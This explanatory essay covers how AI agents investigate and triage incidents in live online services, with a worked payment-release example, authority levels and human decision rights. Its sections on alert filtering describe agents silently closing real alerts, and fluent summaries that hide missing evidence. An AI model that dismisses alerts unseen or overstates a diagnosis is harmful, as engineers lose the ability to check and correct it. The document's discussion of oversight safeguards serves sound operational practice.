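# Human authority over diagnosis and repair when AI agents report the state of a running system

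## How engineers run a live service, and what an agent may be allowed to do

An online service, such as the checkout of a web shop, consists of many programs that run on many machines and call one another over a network. Any of them can fail at any hour, so companies keep an engineer on call to respond when something breaks. The engineer uses measurements to diagnose the problem, then makes a change to restore the service. Over the past few years, researchers and cloud companies have built AI agents that take over parts of this work. An agent here is a language-model system that chooses its next query or action based on what it has found so far. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one that starts investigating when an alert arrives and supplies a plan that covers how to repair the service, check the repair and revert it if necessary. The owners of such a system have to settle which decisions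 about diagnosis and repair stay with people.

### What engineers can see

Engineers learn the state of a running service from its telemetry, the data it emits about itself. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that makes tools for collecting such data, divides telemetry into metrics, logs and traces.

A metric is a number aggregated over a period of time, such as requests per second, the share of requests that fail, or memory in use. Metrics show that something changed and when, but aggregation removes the detail of what happened to any one user. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running services, describes a server that handles 200 requests in every even-numbered second and none in the odd ones. Its average load equals that of a server handling a steady 100 requests a second, but its peak is twice as high. An average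 of latency, the time a request takes, can also hide slow requests. A typical request may take 50 milliseconds while one in twenty takes 20 times as long. Engineers therefore prefer percentiles. The 99th percentile of latency is the time within which 99% of requests finish.

A log is a timestamped message that a program writes about an event. It can include the text of an error or the details of a request, which a metric does not. But according to OpenTelemetry, a log message usually lacks context, such as where the program was called from, and may not be tied to any particular user's request. From ten thousand "payment timed out" messages, engineers can learn that payments are timing out, but not which program is delaying them.

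A trace follows a single request through all the services that handle it and records each step, or span, with its duration. An engineer can see, for example, that a checkout took four seconds and that the payment call took up nearly all of that time. The engineer usually has to check the payment service's own metrics and logs to find out why it was slow. Many systems keep traces for only a sample of requests, so the trace the engineer needs may not have been kept.

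So the three have to be joined, and joining them can introduce errors. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the whole field, lists ways in which the evidence falls short. Some of it is missing, because nobody instrumented a component or because sampling dropped it. Some is distorted by clocks that disagree or by an outdated map of which service calls which. Some arrives after the decision it should have informed. Reasoning cannot recover a measurement that nobody took, so an investigator, human or machine, can only ask for another measurement or report that the evidence cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations.

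A team judges its measurements against a service-level objective, a numerical target such as 99% of calls finishing within 100 milliseconds. Google advises against aiming for 100%, which is unrealistic and slows the release of new software. It recommends an error budget instead, which is an agreed rate at which the service may miss its objective. An alert is an automatic notice that a measurement has crossed a limit. Most alerts can wait in a ticket queue or mailbox, but a page is an alert that interrupts the on-call engineer immediately, even at night. The engineer may then open a runbook, the team's written instructions for a known kind of problem. An incident is the period in which the service misses its objective or is at credible risk of missing it.

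### A payment release that fails

Zhao and colleagues use a faulty payment release to explain incident vocabulary. The version below keeps their causal chain and adds invented numbers for illustration.

A shop takes 100 orders a second, and each order needs one call to the payment service. The objective is that 99% of payment calls finish within 500 milliseconds. At 14:00 the payment team releases a new version that caches an object in memory for every payment and never deletes any of them. Over the next 40 minutes memory fills up. The service reclaims memory by garbage collection, a routine that looks for objects the program no longer uses. The cache still holds all of its objects, so each collection frees less memory than the one before, and the next one follows sooner.

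Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes the loop that follows, which engineers call the "GC death spiral". Garbage collection uses processor time, which slows requests down. More requests are then in progress at once, and they take up more memory, which triggers more collection. At 14:40 fewer than 99% of payment calls meet the limit, and the on-call engineer gets a page.

The checkout service makes the overload worse by retrying. When a payment call has not returned within two seconds, checkout tries again, up to three attempts in all. By 15:00 each attempt has an even chance of timing out. The 100 orders a second now produce 100 first attempts, 50 second ones and 25 third ones, or 175 calls a second to a service that could not handle 100. One order in eight fails all three attempts. Retries multiply further when several layers of software each make their own. Google calculates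 that three layers with up to four attempts each can turn one click into 64 attempts on the database underneath.

The slow payment calls that triggered the page are a symptom, an observable sign that something is wrong. The impact is the lost orders, and the cause is the release. An engineer who confuses these will quickly go wrong here, because the most striking graph at 15:00 shows traffic to the payment service up by three quarters, which looks like a rush of customers that does not exist. Whether something is a symptom or a cause also depends on which team is looking at it. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* gives the example of slow database reads, which are a symptom to the team that runs the database and a cause to the team whose website waits for them. In the same way, slow payment calls are a symptom to the payment team and a cause to the checkout team.

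"Root cause" needs a firmer definition, because almost any chain of causes can be traced further back. Zhao and colleagues define it as the earliest condition in the investigated chain on which an operator could have acted, which in this incident is the release. Google's stricter definition is a defect whose repair gives confidence that the event will not happen again in the same way. It allows several root causes at once, so a missing memory test before release would also count. Zhao and colleagues' definition is more useful at 15:00, when someone has to decide what to do next, though the answer awkwardly depends on how far somebody investigated.

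The engineer can restart the payment service or roll it back to the version from before 14:00. A restart empties the service's memory, and latency drops within a minute or so, but the faulty version is still running and its cache begins to fill again. A rollback removes the cause. Google recommends restarts for servers in this kind of spiral, but advises engineers to identify the source first, try the restart on a small part of the system and go slowly. A restart can shift load onto other servers or leave the service with cold caches, so that each request takes more work. It also erases memory contents that an engineer might have wanted to inspect.

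Even the rollback may not end the incident. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700. A disturbance cuts its capacity to 600, retries start, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the disturbance passes and capacity returns to 1,000, the load stays at 1,400, so the system remains overloaded. If the payment service ends up in that state, the team has to hold traffic back until the retries die down. A rollback command that finishes without an error therefore doesn't show that the service has recovered. Zhao and colleagues count recovery as complete only when the objective and the queues behind the service are back at an acceptable level.

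Their survey divides the work on an incident into six stages, each with its own output:

- Detect: establish that behaviour is abnormal, since when and how badly. Payment latency has been over its limit since 14:40.
- Triage: group related alerts, judge severity and find an owner. The checkout and payment alerts belong to one incident, and it goes to the payment team.
- Localise: rank the places where the cause may lie. The payment service comes first, the network second.
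- Diagnose: explain the mechanism, with evidence and a statement of uncertainty. The new version never empties its cache.
- Mitigate: restore the objective, here by rolling back.
- Learn: turn the verified outcome into a test, a monitor or a better runbook.

In practice, engineers do not always follow this order. Google considers it unlikely that they will fully diagnose a complicated chain of causes during an outage, and advises them to check recent changes and consider reverting them. An engineer who sees that the trouble began 40 minutes after a release can reasonably roll back first and trace the problem to the cache afterwards. Skill at one stage does not carry over to the next. A system that correctly ranks the payment service as the most likely location of the fault has not determined whether to restart the service or roll it back.

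### From anomaly scores to agents

Software has long helped with these stages, and Zhao and colleagues divide its history into three generations. The first turned telemetry into anomaly scores. A first-generation tool would flag payment latency as abnormal and leave the rest to the engineer.

The second generation added a model of which services depend on which, so it could trace the checkout errors back to the payment service. However, it followed the same path through the data for every incident.

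In the third, the result of one query determines the next. An agent that finds slow payment calls can check memory, then the list of recent releases, and can stop and hand over to a person when the evidence runs out. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes one such commercial product, which reads metrics, logs, traces, code changes and deployment history before it proposes a cause and a plan. The important difference from the older tools is that an agent chooses its next step, not that it writes fluently. Somebody therefore has to decide which steps it may take.

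### Levels of authority

Zhao and colleagues grade each system by the strongest thing it does without a new human decision. The last column applies their levels to the payment incident.

| Level | What the system does | What the human still does | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, offline analytic | Scores, classifies or ranks the data it receives | Interprets the result and acts | Flags latency as abnormal |
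| L1, copilot | Retrieves, summarises, explains and recommends | Selects the evidence and carries out every action | Summarises the alerts and suggests the release as the cause |
| L2, read-only investigator | Chooses and runs its own queries | Approves the conclusions and makes all changes | Checks memory, traces and release history unprompted, then reports |
| L3, supervised operator | Prepares or carries out a limited action after explicit approval | Authorises that action | Prepares the rollback and runs it once the engineer agrees |
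| L4, bounded closed loop | Detects, investigates and carries out pre-approved reversible actions | Sets the policy and reviews exceptions | Restarts one payment server under a standing rule, then checks latency |

L3 fits the definition a little awkwardly, since a person does make a new decision there. It differs from L2 in that the agent itself operates the system after that decision. L4 is narrower than the word "autonomous" suggests, because the survey limits the agent to a fixed set of actions and requires a trial on a small part of the system first, a check on the result, and a switch that turns the agent off. Most of the 22 language-model systems that the survey audited stop well below L4.

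The grading does not depend on the size of the model or the number of agents that work together, because the survey distinguishes between capability, authority and evidence. Capability is what a system can do, authority is what it may do without asking, and evidence is what tests have established about how well it does it. An agent that is excellent at diagnosis may have permission only to read, while a simple controller that diagnoses nothing may have permission to perform one recovery action. More data can increase an agent's confidence in its diagnosis, but it does not widen the set of actions the agent may take. Evidence lags behind both capability and authority. AWS advertises that its agent shortens the resolution of incidents "from hours to minutes", but its product overview offers no trial or comparison to support this claim about capability. Similarly, an agent that names the right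 cause in old incident records has produced evidence about its diagnosis, but not about whether it can safely roll back a busy payment service.

Commercial products build part of this separation into their settings. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a guide to its Azure SRE Agent, explains that permissions determine which resources the agent can reach, while a separate run mode determines whether it must ask before acting. In review mode the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for approval; in autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft explains elsewhere that an agent with read-only permission must request an administrator's authorisation if someone asks it to restart a service. Microsoft also offers a read-only mode for agents that should never act. Read-only mode corresponds roughly to L2 and review mode to L3. Autonomous mode by itself only removes the need for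 approval, so it amounts to L4 only if the team adds the limits and checks that the survey requires.

### Four decision rights

A single level still doesn't show who decides what, because human authority over an incident consists of four separate decision rights. The first is to accept a diagnosis, which declares the cause settled so that others can build on it. The second is to authorise one particular action on the live system. The third is to stop or override the agent while it is working. The fourth is to set the rules for which actions need approval, which credentials the agent holds, and who has the other three rights.

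A team can delegate one of these and keep the rest. Suppose the payment team lets its agent restart one server at a time without asking. The team has delegated only the authority to approve that action. The cause remains undecided until the on-call engineer has checked the release, any engineer on duty can suspend the agent, and the service owner can withdraw the permission the next morning. Another team might do the reverse and accept the agent's diagnosis when deciding whom to wake, but require a person to approve every change.

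The first two powers are the easiest to confuse, because a single button often covers both. Microsoft illustrates review mode with an agent that finds an application slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. An administrator who presses "Approve" authorises the restart but is not asked whether high memory use is the cause or, as in the payment incident, another symptom of a bad release. If the team then closes the incident, it has accepted a diagnosis that nobody examined.

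Engineers can also give up rule-setting by leaving a default unchanged. The same guide recommends review mode for production incidents, and review mode is the default for a new agent. But an incident response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a class of incidents, defaults to autonomous mode. An engineer who writes such a plan without changing that setting has delegated the authorisation of changes to the agent, within the agent's permissions, perhaps without noticing that there was a choice.

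## Deciding which alerts reach a person

An agent that closes an alert no engineer has seen uses one of the four decision rights, because it accepts, on the team's behalf, the diagnosis that the service is fine. Read-only permission does not prevent this, because closing an alert changes nothing in the running service. Teams still have good reason to want agents to filter alerts, since alerts are draining for the people who receive them and a large share can be false.

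### What a page costs the engineer

At Google, the engineer on call for a service that customers use directly typically has five minutes to respond to a page. Google's *Being On-Call* allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift because finding the cause of an incident, repairing the service, writing up the event and fixing the bugs behind it take six hours on average. Most shifts should have no incidents. The limit is based on one company's average, not on an experiment, and a team whose incidents need less follow-up could presumably handle more.

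Google's *On-Call* describes a hypothetical team that regularly exceeds the limit, with five incidents a shift. Its engineers have time to stop the immediate damage but not to find the cause, so the bugs remain and can set off more pages. Some engineers leave for quieter teams.

Being on call disturbs sleep even on nights when nothing happens. In a small laboratory study, *The Intention to React to Sounds Induces Sleep Disturbances*, researchers told some sleepers that they were "on call" and would have to react to sounds. These people woke more often and slept for less of their time in bed, whether or not any sounds followed. *On-call work and health*, a 2004 review, describes 198 American train engineers who kept logs for 14 days and had more trouble falling and staying asleep when they were on call. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners’ Sleep* gives two likely reasons, the unpredictability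 of calls and the worry about missing one. None of these people ran online services, but the reasons apply to anyone with a pager. An agent that removes nine pages in ten may therefore restore much less than nine tenths of the lost sleep if someone must still keep a phone by the bed.

Once awake, the engineer has to work out what the alert means. Badly written alerts add to cognitive load, the amount of information a person must hold in mind and process at once. *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) analysed more than 4 million alerts from two years at Huawei Cloud and surveyed 18 of its on-call engineers. All 18 agreed that vague names such as "Instance x is abnormal" hamper diagnosis, and 11 rated the effect as high. Sixteen agreed that wrong severity labels do harm. The study estimated that a team can deal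 with at most 200 alerts an hour, and experienced engineers confirmed this. These are opinions about what slows engineers down, not counts of the faults they missed.

In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems fired at least 200 alerts a minute on average. Some fired tens of thousands a day without a failure, often because a threshold was so low that normal fluctuations crossed it, or because a scheduled restart set off the same alerts every night.

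People who receive too many alerts, especially false ones, learn to disregard them. This is called alert fatigue. Google warns that an engineer who gets low-priority alerts every hour may give serious ones too little attention. It also describes a subtler case, in which an engineer is paged for the fourth time in a week and is tempted to assume that the outside system that caused the first three pages also caused this one. The guess is sensible each time, so the habit is hard to break.

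Industrial control rooms have the same problem with higher stakes. In July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, concludes that an excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists control screens that gave no overview of the process and a shut valve that the control system showed as open. Fewer alarms would not have corrected the false valve reading, so the accident supports limits on alarms but doesn't show how much they would have helped.

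### Why a good detector produces mostly false alerts

Careful engineers can still end up with mostly false alerts, because real faults are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a team's monitoring runs 10,000 checks a week and that 10 of them coincide with a real fault. The checks detect 95% of real faults and raise a false alarm in 1% of the other cases. Each week the team gets:

- real alerts: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
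- false alerts: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100
- share of alerts that are real: 9.5 / (9.5 + 100) ≈ 9%

At a 1% error rate, the 9,990 healthy checks produce about 100 false alerts, while detecting 95% of the ten faults adds only nine or ten real ones. The team gets nearly eight alerts per 12-hour shift, and about nine in ten are false.

If an agent between the checks and the pager keeps 98% of the real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones, about 9.3 real alerts and 10 false ones get through each week. That means 48% of the alerts that reach the engineer are real, and the engineer gets an average of fewer than one and a half per shift. The agent also drops 0.19 real alerts a week, or about ten a year, without anyone being notified.

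Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many real alerts the engineers were already missing. If tired engineers act on 95% of real alerts when nine in ten alerts are false, and on 97% or more when half are real, the team catches slightly more faults with the agent than without it. That gain disappears if the agent keeps noticeably less than 98% of real alerts.

### Rules, groups, scripts and agents

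A team can get much of the same benefit by improving its alert rules, without having an agent drop alerts. In the illustrative example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would leave 10 false alerts a week and make about half of all alerts real. But a stricter rule usually detects fewer faults or detects them later, so teams change what they measure as well as the threshold. After the note-taking company Evernote moved to the cloud, it stopped chasing signals from inside its databases and concentrated on whether its service responded to users, according to its account in Google's handbook. By the same principle, in the payment incident, slow payment calls would page someone and rising memory would create a ticket.

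Google also tests new alerts before they page anyone. For about a week, a new alert might email its author instead, and the team uses the number of emails to decide whether it could handle that many pages. Anyone can read a fixed rule and see why it paged someone, but rules are easy to neglect. One system in the study by Yu and colleagues had 59,607 active rules, more than any team could review by hand. Language-model agents in the study proposed improvements to 1,174 rules, and engineers accepted 375 of them. People still set the rules under this arrangement, and reading a bad proposal takes a few minutes during the day.

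Grouping reduces the number of alerts per incident. The payment release could set off separate alerts for payment latency, memory, checkout errors and traffic, all with one cause. Google advises teams to aim for one alert per incident, so that the engineer can work on the problem instead of sorting duplicates. But grouping does little to reduce unrelated false alarms, and it can hide a second fault. If a database disk fills up at 14:50, a rule that groups alerts by time and service may add the disk warning to the payment incident, whose engineer is busy with the rollback.

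Yu and colleagues use a statistical filter to remove alerts that have no connection with failures. They add an artificial alert that fires every minute and train a model to find which real alerts regularly occur alongside it. An alert that fires almost constantly, whatever the condition of the service, is probably noise. The company has used this filter for more than a year, and it removed 94.8% of alerts across four services. However, that figure measures only how many alerts were removed. An alert that fires every night because of a restart will look the same on the night the restart fails.

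Another design uses a language model but doesn't let it decide whom to alert. Explain Analyze's *Your Alert Triage Doesn't Need an Autonomous Agent*, a post on a technical blog, proposes that engineers write a fixed set of queries for each alert. When the alert fires, a script runs them all, and the model writes a one-paragraph summary with the raw results attached below. In the post's hypothetical example of the alternative, an agent blames slow checkouts on a recent release, although it has already retrieved evidence of the real cause, a database session open for 18 hours. The engineer trusts the summary and spends 20 minutes on a pointless rollback. The post concedes that a model could make the same mistake with scripted queries, but the engineer would have the evidence on the same screen.

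Under this design, a bad summary can at worst mislead someone who is already awake. However, the queries need maintenance. If someone renames a column, a query that uses the old name can return nothing, and the summary loses information without anyone noticing. An unfamiliar kind of incident gets no summary at all. Explain Analyze offers an argument but no measurements, although it suggests a sensible test, which is to run both designs on the last quarter's pages and compare their summaries with the causes that engineers eventually established.

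The remaining option is an agent that reads every alert and decides whom to wake. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes one that checks each alert against a written paging rule. Most measurements of such filters come from computer security, where analysts review alerts about possible attacks, and the results vary widely.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model that received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and details of the people and devices involved. The model cut false alerts from 32.7 a day to about three, close to the 90% reduction assumed above. But it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack. Some attacks had set off several alerts, so closing one did not always hide the attack, but 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no alert left. If the illustrative team's agent made this error at the same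 rate, it would close 175 to 260 real alerts a year instead of ten.

Other tests went much better. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly classified 48 of 50 real alerts and all 50 false ones. On a second set, it correctly classified all 30 false alerts and four of the five real ones. Four out of five is compatible with a true detection rate from below 30% to above 99%, so the second result is almost no help in estimating how many attacks the model would miss in regular use. Half the alerts in the first set were real, which is far from the mix an alert filter normally handles.

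*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) helps to explain why results differ. It compared five existing approaches on 1,247 alerts, and all five missed the same 26 attacks. Depending on the approach, at least one query returned nothing in 97 to 208 of the 225 attack investigations. Agents that retrieved no records at all often dismissed the attack, apparently because they treated a failed search as a sign that nothing had happened. AIDA, a new system the researchers designed to investigate more reliably, met an empty result in only ten attack investigations and wrongly dismissed seven attacks. It therefore kept about 97% of the attacks, close to the figure in the illustration. However, the researchers tested AIDA on the same alerts they had used to study the earlier failures, and new alerts may be harder for it.

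Alert triage may be easier in operations than in security, where attackers try to look like ordinary users. But empty query results could be harder to interpret in operations, because a crashed service often stops sending telemetry, and an agent that searches its logs for errors will find none. A team that lets an agent dismiss alerts should at least forbid it to do so when its queries return no data.

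### Whether cheap attention should mean more checks

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that every alert threshold is a way to ration human attention. Teams ignore a queue that is slightly longer than usual because it isn't worth waking an engineer to look at it. If having an agent look costs almost nothing, he argues, teams should run thousands of checks where they now run fifty, and perhaps have an agent read every line of the logs. Tane is building a product for this purpose and gives no measurements.

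The payment incident shows why the idea is attractive. Memory rose for 40 minutes after the 14:00 release before anyone was paged, but few teams would page someone just because memory is higher than yesterday. An agent that compared memory before and after every release could have reported the rise at 14:15, while customers could still pay normally.

But more checks also mean more false alarms. If the illustrative team ran 100,000 checks a week instead of 10,000 and found twice as many real faults, which is a generous assumption, the checks would produce 19 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. An agent that dismissed 90% of the false alerts would let about 100 through, as many as the engineers received before they had an agent. To get back to about ten false alerts, it would have to dismiss 99% of them, and a filter that strict is likely to drop more real alerts too. The table compares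 the illustrative cases.

| Arrangement | Real alerts that reach a person, per week | False alerts that reach a person, per week | Share that are real | Real alerts the agent drops, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 checks, no agent | 9.5 | 100 | 9% | None |
| 10,000 checks, agent keeps 98% of real alerts | 9.3 | 10 | 48% | 10 |
| 10,000 checks, agent errs as in *Dynamic Reasoning* | 4.5 to 6.1 | 10 | 31% to 38% | 175 to 260 |
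| 100,000 checks, agent keeps 98% of real alerts | 18.6 | 100 | 16% | 20 |

Using a language model to read every alert also costs money. Yu and colleagues chose a small conventional model for their filter because a language model would have been too expensive and too slow for so many alerts. At 200 alerts a minute, a system produces 288,000 a day, and 140 such systems produce about 40 million. Even at an assumed tenth of a cent per alert, reading them all would cost about $40,000 a day. This cost falls as models become cheaper, and a team can reduce it today by having simple software remove obvious repeats first.

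A deeper problem with Tane's argument is that thresholds do more than ration engineers' attention. The objective for payment calls is the level of service the shop has agreed to provide, so missing it would be worth a page even if engineers never got tired. Checks that take little effort are useful for finding trouble before it reaches that point, and most of what they find can wait for a ticket in the morning. Tane is right that teams should look at more weak signals, but that doesn't mean more of those signals should be able to wake someone.

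Engineers still have work to do when the agent reads the alerts first. Suppose an engineer needs ten minutes to investigate an alert and two minutes to read the agent's reasons for dismissing one. Without the agent, the 109 weekly alerts take 18 hours. With it, the 19 that get through take a little over three hours and the 90 dismissal reports take another three. This cuts the work by two thirds, and the reports can wait until daytime. The agent saves this time only if the engineer trusts its reports. If each report needs the same ten minutes of investigation, the agent saves no time, though it may still wake the engineer less often. With ten times as many checks, there are 900 reports a week, which take 30 hours to read, and in practice people will stop reading them.

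### Finding wrong dismissals

Tane suggests that a team start with its noisiest alert. For two weeks, the agent posts its assessment before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often the engineer concluded anything that the agent had not. This trial takes little effort and shows whether the reports are readable, but it is a poor test of whether the agent is safe to leave in charge. The noisiest alert is the least likely to be real, and in the illustrative example, a program that dismissed every alert would be right 91% of the time. The engineer has also read the agent's assessment first, so the two opinions are not independent.

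Two weeks is too short in any case. The illustrative team gets 9.5 real alerts a week, so an agent that wrongly dismisses 2% of them will usually make no such mistake in two weeks. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, the team would need about 150 real alerts in a row with no wrong dismissal, which takes 16 weeks. The team can get some of these alerts sooner from old incidents if it still has their telemetry.

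After the agent goes live, engineers can re-examine a random sample of the alerts it dismissed. If they check nine of the 90 or so dismissals each week, and the agent drops real alerts as often as the model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, they will find a dropped fault every two or three weeks. If the agent keeps 98% of real alerts, they will find about one a year. Finding none therefore suggests that the agent isn't failing badly, but gives little evidence of whether it drops five faults a year or fifteen. Engineers can improve their chances of finding dropped faults by taking more of the sample from the riskiest dismissals, such as those where a query returned nothing or where the service handles money.

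The team also needs some paging rules that the agent cannot override. In the shop, one rule could page the on-call engineer whenever fewer than 99% of payment calls meet their limit. The agent may still page the engineer earlier. If it dismisses the memory warning at 14:15 as a normal effect of the release, the page still comes at 14:40, so the mistake delays the response by 25 minutes rather than the whole afternoon. The rule should make no exception for recent releases, since a release broke the service. Such rules have to be few and closely tied to harm that users can notice, or they will bring back the false alerts that the agent was meant to remove.

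Finally, the team can count the incidents that customers report before anyone is paged. This is the only measure that does not depend on the team's own monitoring. For each incident, an engineer checks whether the monitoring raised an alert that the agent then closed, or raised none. In the illustrative system, the monitoring checks miss 5% of real faults, or 26 a year, and the agent closes the alerts for another ten. A team that blamed the agent for all 36 would be fixing the wrong component most of the time. The count will always be too low, because a customer whose payment fails three times may buy elsewhere without reporting it, and the team learns of each incident only after it has done damage.

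## Having the agent assemble the state of the system

When an alert goes out, the on-call engineer still has to reach a laptop and open several tools, while an agent can start querying immediately and combine what it finds into a single account of what is wrong. If that account is mistaken, even a read-only agent can cause harm indirectly, because an engineer in the middle of an incident rarely has time to repeat the investigation before acting.

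### An investigation step by step

The agent first chooses which service and which period to examine. The page concerns payment calls, so it starts with the payment service. If it looked only at the ten minutes before the page, it would find memory almost full but miss the release at 14:00. A window that starts at 13:30 is better because it includes the release and half an hour of healthy behaviour for comparison. In a blog post for the software company Elastic, Rengifo gives an agent a fixed order for investigating slow checkouts. The agent identifies the service, environment and time range, queries the slowest traces and then the logs, and compares the results with the last healthy period. The list has no step for checking recent changes, which would be a serious omission in this incident.

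Recent changes are quick to look up. In the conference slides *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, Amazon engineer Papapanagiotou proposes a "context card" that software assembles within 30 seconds of an alert. The 30 seconds is a target, not a measured result. The card lists the service, its region and owner, the last deployment, recent configuration changes and the requests that fail most. With such a card, the engineer in the payment incident would know by 14:41 that the payment team had released a new version 40 minutes before the page.

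A recent release is a good lead but weak proof of the cause. If a team makes 20 releases at random times over a ten-hour day, about three in four 40-minute periods contain at least one. An agent that always blames the latest release will therefore usually find a recent one, even when the release didn't cause the problem.

The agent next queries metrics, logs and traces. In this invented example, memory is at 95% by 14:50, and payment calls have risen from 100 to 124 a second. The logs contain thousands of timeout messages, and the traces show that slow checkouts spend nearly all their time waiting for the payment call. Three causes could still explain this: the release, a rush of customers, and a network fault between checkout and payments.

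To tell them apart, the agent has to join the records, which means matching the ones that share a value. When it joins payment calls by order number, the 124 calls turn out to belong to only 100 orders. One attempt in five is timing out, and the extra 24 calls are retries. Suppose one of the ten payment servers missed the release and still runs the old version. Joining by software version then shows that its memory is steady at 40%, while memory on the other nine has been climbing. A join by time shows that memory started to rise at 14:00 and that the extra calls came only after 14:40.

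A good investigator considers all three causes possible until a result contradicts one of them, and chooses the next query by working out what result each cause would produce.

| Query | If the release is the cause | If customers are rushing in | If the network is slow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long do payment calls take? | Longer | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| How many separate orders arrive each second? | 100, as usual | More than 100 | 100, as usual | 100 |
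| On which servers is memory rising? | Only those with the new version | All of them | None | Only those with the new version |

The first query is the obvious one, but it doesn't rule out any of the three causes. The second rules out the rush of customers. The third distinguishes all three causes, so an agent with time for only one more query should run the third.

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case from a public set of test incidents. Something failed between 04:00 and 04:30, and the evidence pointed to six components. Two databases had brief spikes in connections soon after 04:00, but the service as a whole was not affected until 04:19, so the model discarded them. One program was slow and had used an unusual amount of processor time since 04:19. The machine it ran on was also busy, but a second program on that machine was healthy, which suggested that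 the machine was not at fault. The model then checked the database behind the slow program before naming the program as the cause.

The agent also has to decide when to stop. According to Zhao and colleagues, after each result it can query again, run a test, act if it has permission, escalate to a person, or stop. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes a read-only diagnostic agent with an explicit rule for this. For most alerts about a failing program, the agent cannot submit its report until it has retrieved the program's state and at least one confirming metric, log or event. If it tries earlier, the software shows which evidence is missing.

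An ARGUS investigation can also end because the agent runs out of tool calls or steps, the model fails, no tools are available, or the model answers in text without submitting a report. Only an accepted report means that the agent had the minimum evidence, so the engineer needs to know why the investigation ended. ARGUS includes the reason in its output.

### The four parts of an operational agent

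Zhao and colleagues sort the machinery behind these steps into four "planes". The evidence plane collects telemetry, code, change records and the map of which service calls which, and ties each record to a component, a version and a time. The cognitive plane holds the candidate causes, along with the evidence for and against each, and chooses the next query. The tool plane is the agent's only route to the live systems. It has separate commands for reading, testing and changing things, and it blocks calls that break the permission rules or exceed the budget. The assurance plane checks the evidence for contradictions and any proposed change before and after it happens. People use this plane to approve, correct or take over.

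Each plane can fail in its own way. With a weak evidence plane, the agent may quote memory figures from the test copy of the payment service. With a weak cognitive plane, it may settle on a rush of customers at 14:45 as the cause and spend the remaining time trying to confirm it. An unrestricted command line in the tool plane lets the agent bypass every other rule. Weak assurance lets a wrong diagnosis lead to a harmful change. Asking the model to review its own reasoning cannot replace assurance, because a coherent explanation can still be wrong.

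The division helps a team repair the right part. In ten tests, ARGUS made 82 tool calls, of which seven failed. Senja and colleagues traced all seven failures to the agent's lack of access to the data it asked for, so a better model would have received the same refusals.

### What companies report from their own use

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm fired because responses from one model were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with evidence and a recommended next step. It reported that customers were affected and that the cause was either a bug or the way capacity was scaling. Leaving both causes open is reasonable when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. The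 engineer then had to choose between escalating the problem and having the bug fixed.

The agent's access to Amazon's cloud accounts is read-only, and 96.9% of its tool calls read data. Somarouthu says the team can put the other calls behind controls. Some of the agent's actions still have effects outside the service, since it posts its findings on tickets and can file tickets with other teams.

A week earlier, the agent had investigated an alarm that looked like a shortage of capacity across a whole model. It used request IDs to match each error to the record of which servers had handled the request, and traced 96.5% of the errors to two "cells", isolated groups of servers. It then suspected uneven quotas, and its checks exposed a bug in another system that Kiro depends on. Somarouthu writes that the other cells had no errors, which leaves the last 3.5% unexplained. They may be errors that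 the agent could not match to a cell, and a careful brief would include that possibility. Somarouthu concedes that an engineer could have done the same matching, but not in the middle of a weekend night across dozens of accounts.

Anthropic uses its model Claude as the first responder when the system that builds and tests its engineers' code breaks. One agent sends others to query each source, such as metrics, logs, code changes and chat channels, then combines their findings in a situation report. The company reports a median of 14 minutes from the opening of an incident to the first analysis. In the fastest cases, Claude identifies the root cause in its first report, within four minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is not always right the first time, and engineers can redirect an investigation while it runs.

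These are the companies' own claims about products they sell, and both figures measure how quickly an answer arrived, not whether it was correct. Somarouthu mentions hundreds of corrections and thousands of completed runs. The ratio between them isn't an error rate, because the system stores each correction once and unnoticed mistakes are never corrected.

CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, published another team's account of a similar tool. The tool groups about 40 daily alerts into 12 investigations, each of which costs roughly four cents. Engineers read a summary in under two minutes instead of spending 15 to 20 minutes on manual triage. By these figures, the team saves around three hours a day if engineers can rely on the summary without repeating the triage.

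Fourteen minutes is also a long time in the payment incident. If the analysis arrives at 14:54, retries are already adding load. The agent would do better to post the list of recent changes within a minute, so that the engineer can consider a rollback early, and add the full analysis when it is ready.

### How a convincing account can be wrong

An engineer with five tools open can see that one of them is blank, but an agent's fluent summary can hide that gap. Sampling often causes such gaps. Suppose the shop keeps one trace in 100, and a separate bug breaks one order in 10,000. Over 40 minutes the shop takes 240,000 orders, and 24 of them hit the bug. There is a 79% chance that the shop kept none of those 24 traces, so an agent's failure to find one is very weak evidence that no orders failed.

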